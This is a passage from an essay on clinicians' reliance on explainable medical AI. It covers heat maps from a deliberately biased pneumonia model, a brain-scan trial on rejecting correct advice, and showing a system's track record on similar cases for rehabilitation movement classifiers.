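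In some cases, the researchers used predictions from a deliberately biased model. One version gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted parts of the X-ray unrelated to pneumonia, so a clinician who understood them had good reason to reject the prediction.

| Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI | Prediction only | With heat map |
|---|---|---|
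| Normal model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 points. Adding heat maps raised it by about 2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from a 2.7-point drop to a 7.2-point gain, and even a 7.2-point gain would leave clinicians less accurate than without AI.

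The bias in this experiment resembles the shortcuts in gait data. Clinicians in the experiment did not act on the bias even though the explanation showed it. A named feature might have worked better than a heat map, since few doctors would overlook a display that gave "age over 80" as the main reason for diagnosing pneumonia. But many shortcuts, such as the site differences hidden in the gait measurements of Sifat and colleagues, have no such obvious name.

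### When doctors reject correct advice

In a trial with brain scans, clinicians caused more harm by rejecting correct outputs than by accepting wrong ones, although most of the worry about explanations concerns the wrong outputs they accept. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports on the trial, which appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health*. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) seems to be an earlier version of the trial paper, since the design and number of participants are the same.

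Fifty radiologists and 75 less experienced doctors and trainees looked for bleeding in 50 head scans. They read every scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with an AI's prediction, and once with the prediction plus annotations on the scan. The AI was right in 80% of cases.

Yesil reports that correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84. At that rate, a doctor who is right 80% of the time alone would be right 88% of the time. But this figure covers only cases where the AI was right. It also compares annotated advice with no AI, so, like the neurosurgeons' 6 points, it combines the benefit of the prediction with that of the annotation.

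The earlier abstract is more informative about the annotations. Gaube and colleagues found that the annotations made doctors less likely to reject correct advice and improved their performance, especially on difficult scans with a bleed. This supports the part of premise 4 about accepting correct outputs.

Annotations may work here because they mark evidence that the doctor can judge independently. If an outline surrounds a small bright patch, a radiologist can look at the patch and decide whether it is blood without knowing how the network found it. An ECG system could similarly mark the beat with a missing P wave. A movement classifier could link to the second of video in which the trunk leaned forward, rather than highlight a stretch of acceleration data.

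Whether rejecting good advice does more harm than accepting bad advice depends partly on how often the AI is right. Suppose doctors reject 10% of right outputs and accept 30% of wrong ones, and every such decision is an error:

| 50 scans | Errors from rejecting right outputs | Errors from accepting wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| AI right in 80% | 4 of 40 | 3 of 10 |
| AI right in 50% | 2.5 of 25 | 7.5 of 25 |

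The doctors behave the same way in both rows, but the larger problem is different. Some of the stroke experiments used an AI that was wrong in half the cases, which makes over-reliance look worse than it would be with a good system in a clinic. A trial with an accurate AI makes over-reliance look less serious.

Rejecting correct outputs was also the larger problem in *Calibrating Reliance*, one of the few experiments to include a sensor recording. It reports simulations with more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, including ECG reading. Participants decided before seeing the AI's advice, which raised their accuracy by only 2 points on average. People may be reluctant to change an answer they have already committed to. Xu and colleagues recommend deciding first to protect against wrong outputs, but this could therefore also lead doctors to reject correct ones.

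### Showing how the system did on similar cases

Knowing an AI's past performance might help clinicians tell right outputs from wrong ones, even if explanations do not reliably do so. In Wang's experiment, reported in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, 272 people made better decisions when they knew how well the AI had done on similar past cases.

The similar images in Xu and colleagues' study always had the same label as the AI's diagnosis, so they could only support that diagnosis. A track record on similar cases can also count against the system's output. If the system called a movement "normal" but was wrong about nine of the 20 most similar movements, the therapist learns that it handles this kind of movement badly.

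The onboarding experiment by Lee, Ng and colleagues came close to this. However, its stroke therapists looked at similar movements before they began deciding, whereas a track record for each output would appear during each decision.

Such a record is hard to compute from rehabilitation datasets. If the system was right about 16 of 20 similar movements, its true accuracy on movements of that kind could plausibly be between 58% and 92%. For 11 out of 20, the range is 34% to 74%. The two ranges overlap, so a therapist can't conclude much from a difference of a few cases. Using 200 similar movements would narrow the ranges, but in a dataset of 15 patients, some of those movements may not be very similar.

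Identity leakage can also inflate the record, because the movements most like a patient's latest attempt are often that patient's earlier ones. Developers should therefore compute the record from outputs on patients left out of training. The display should give the number of patients as well as the number of movements, because twenty movements from two people are much weaker evidence than twenty movements from twenty people.
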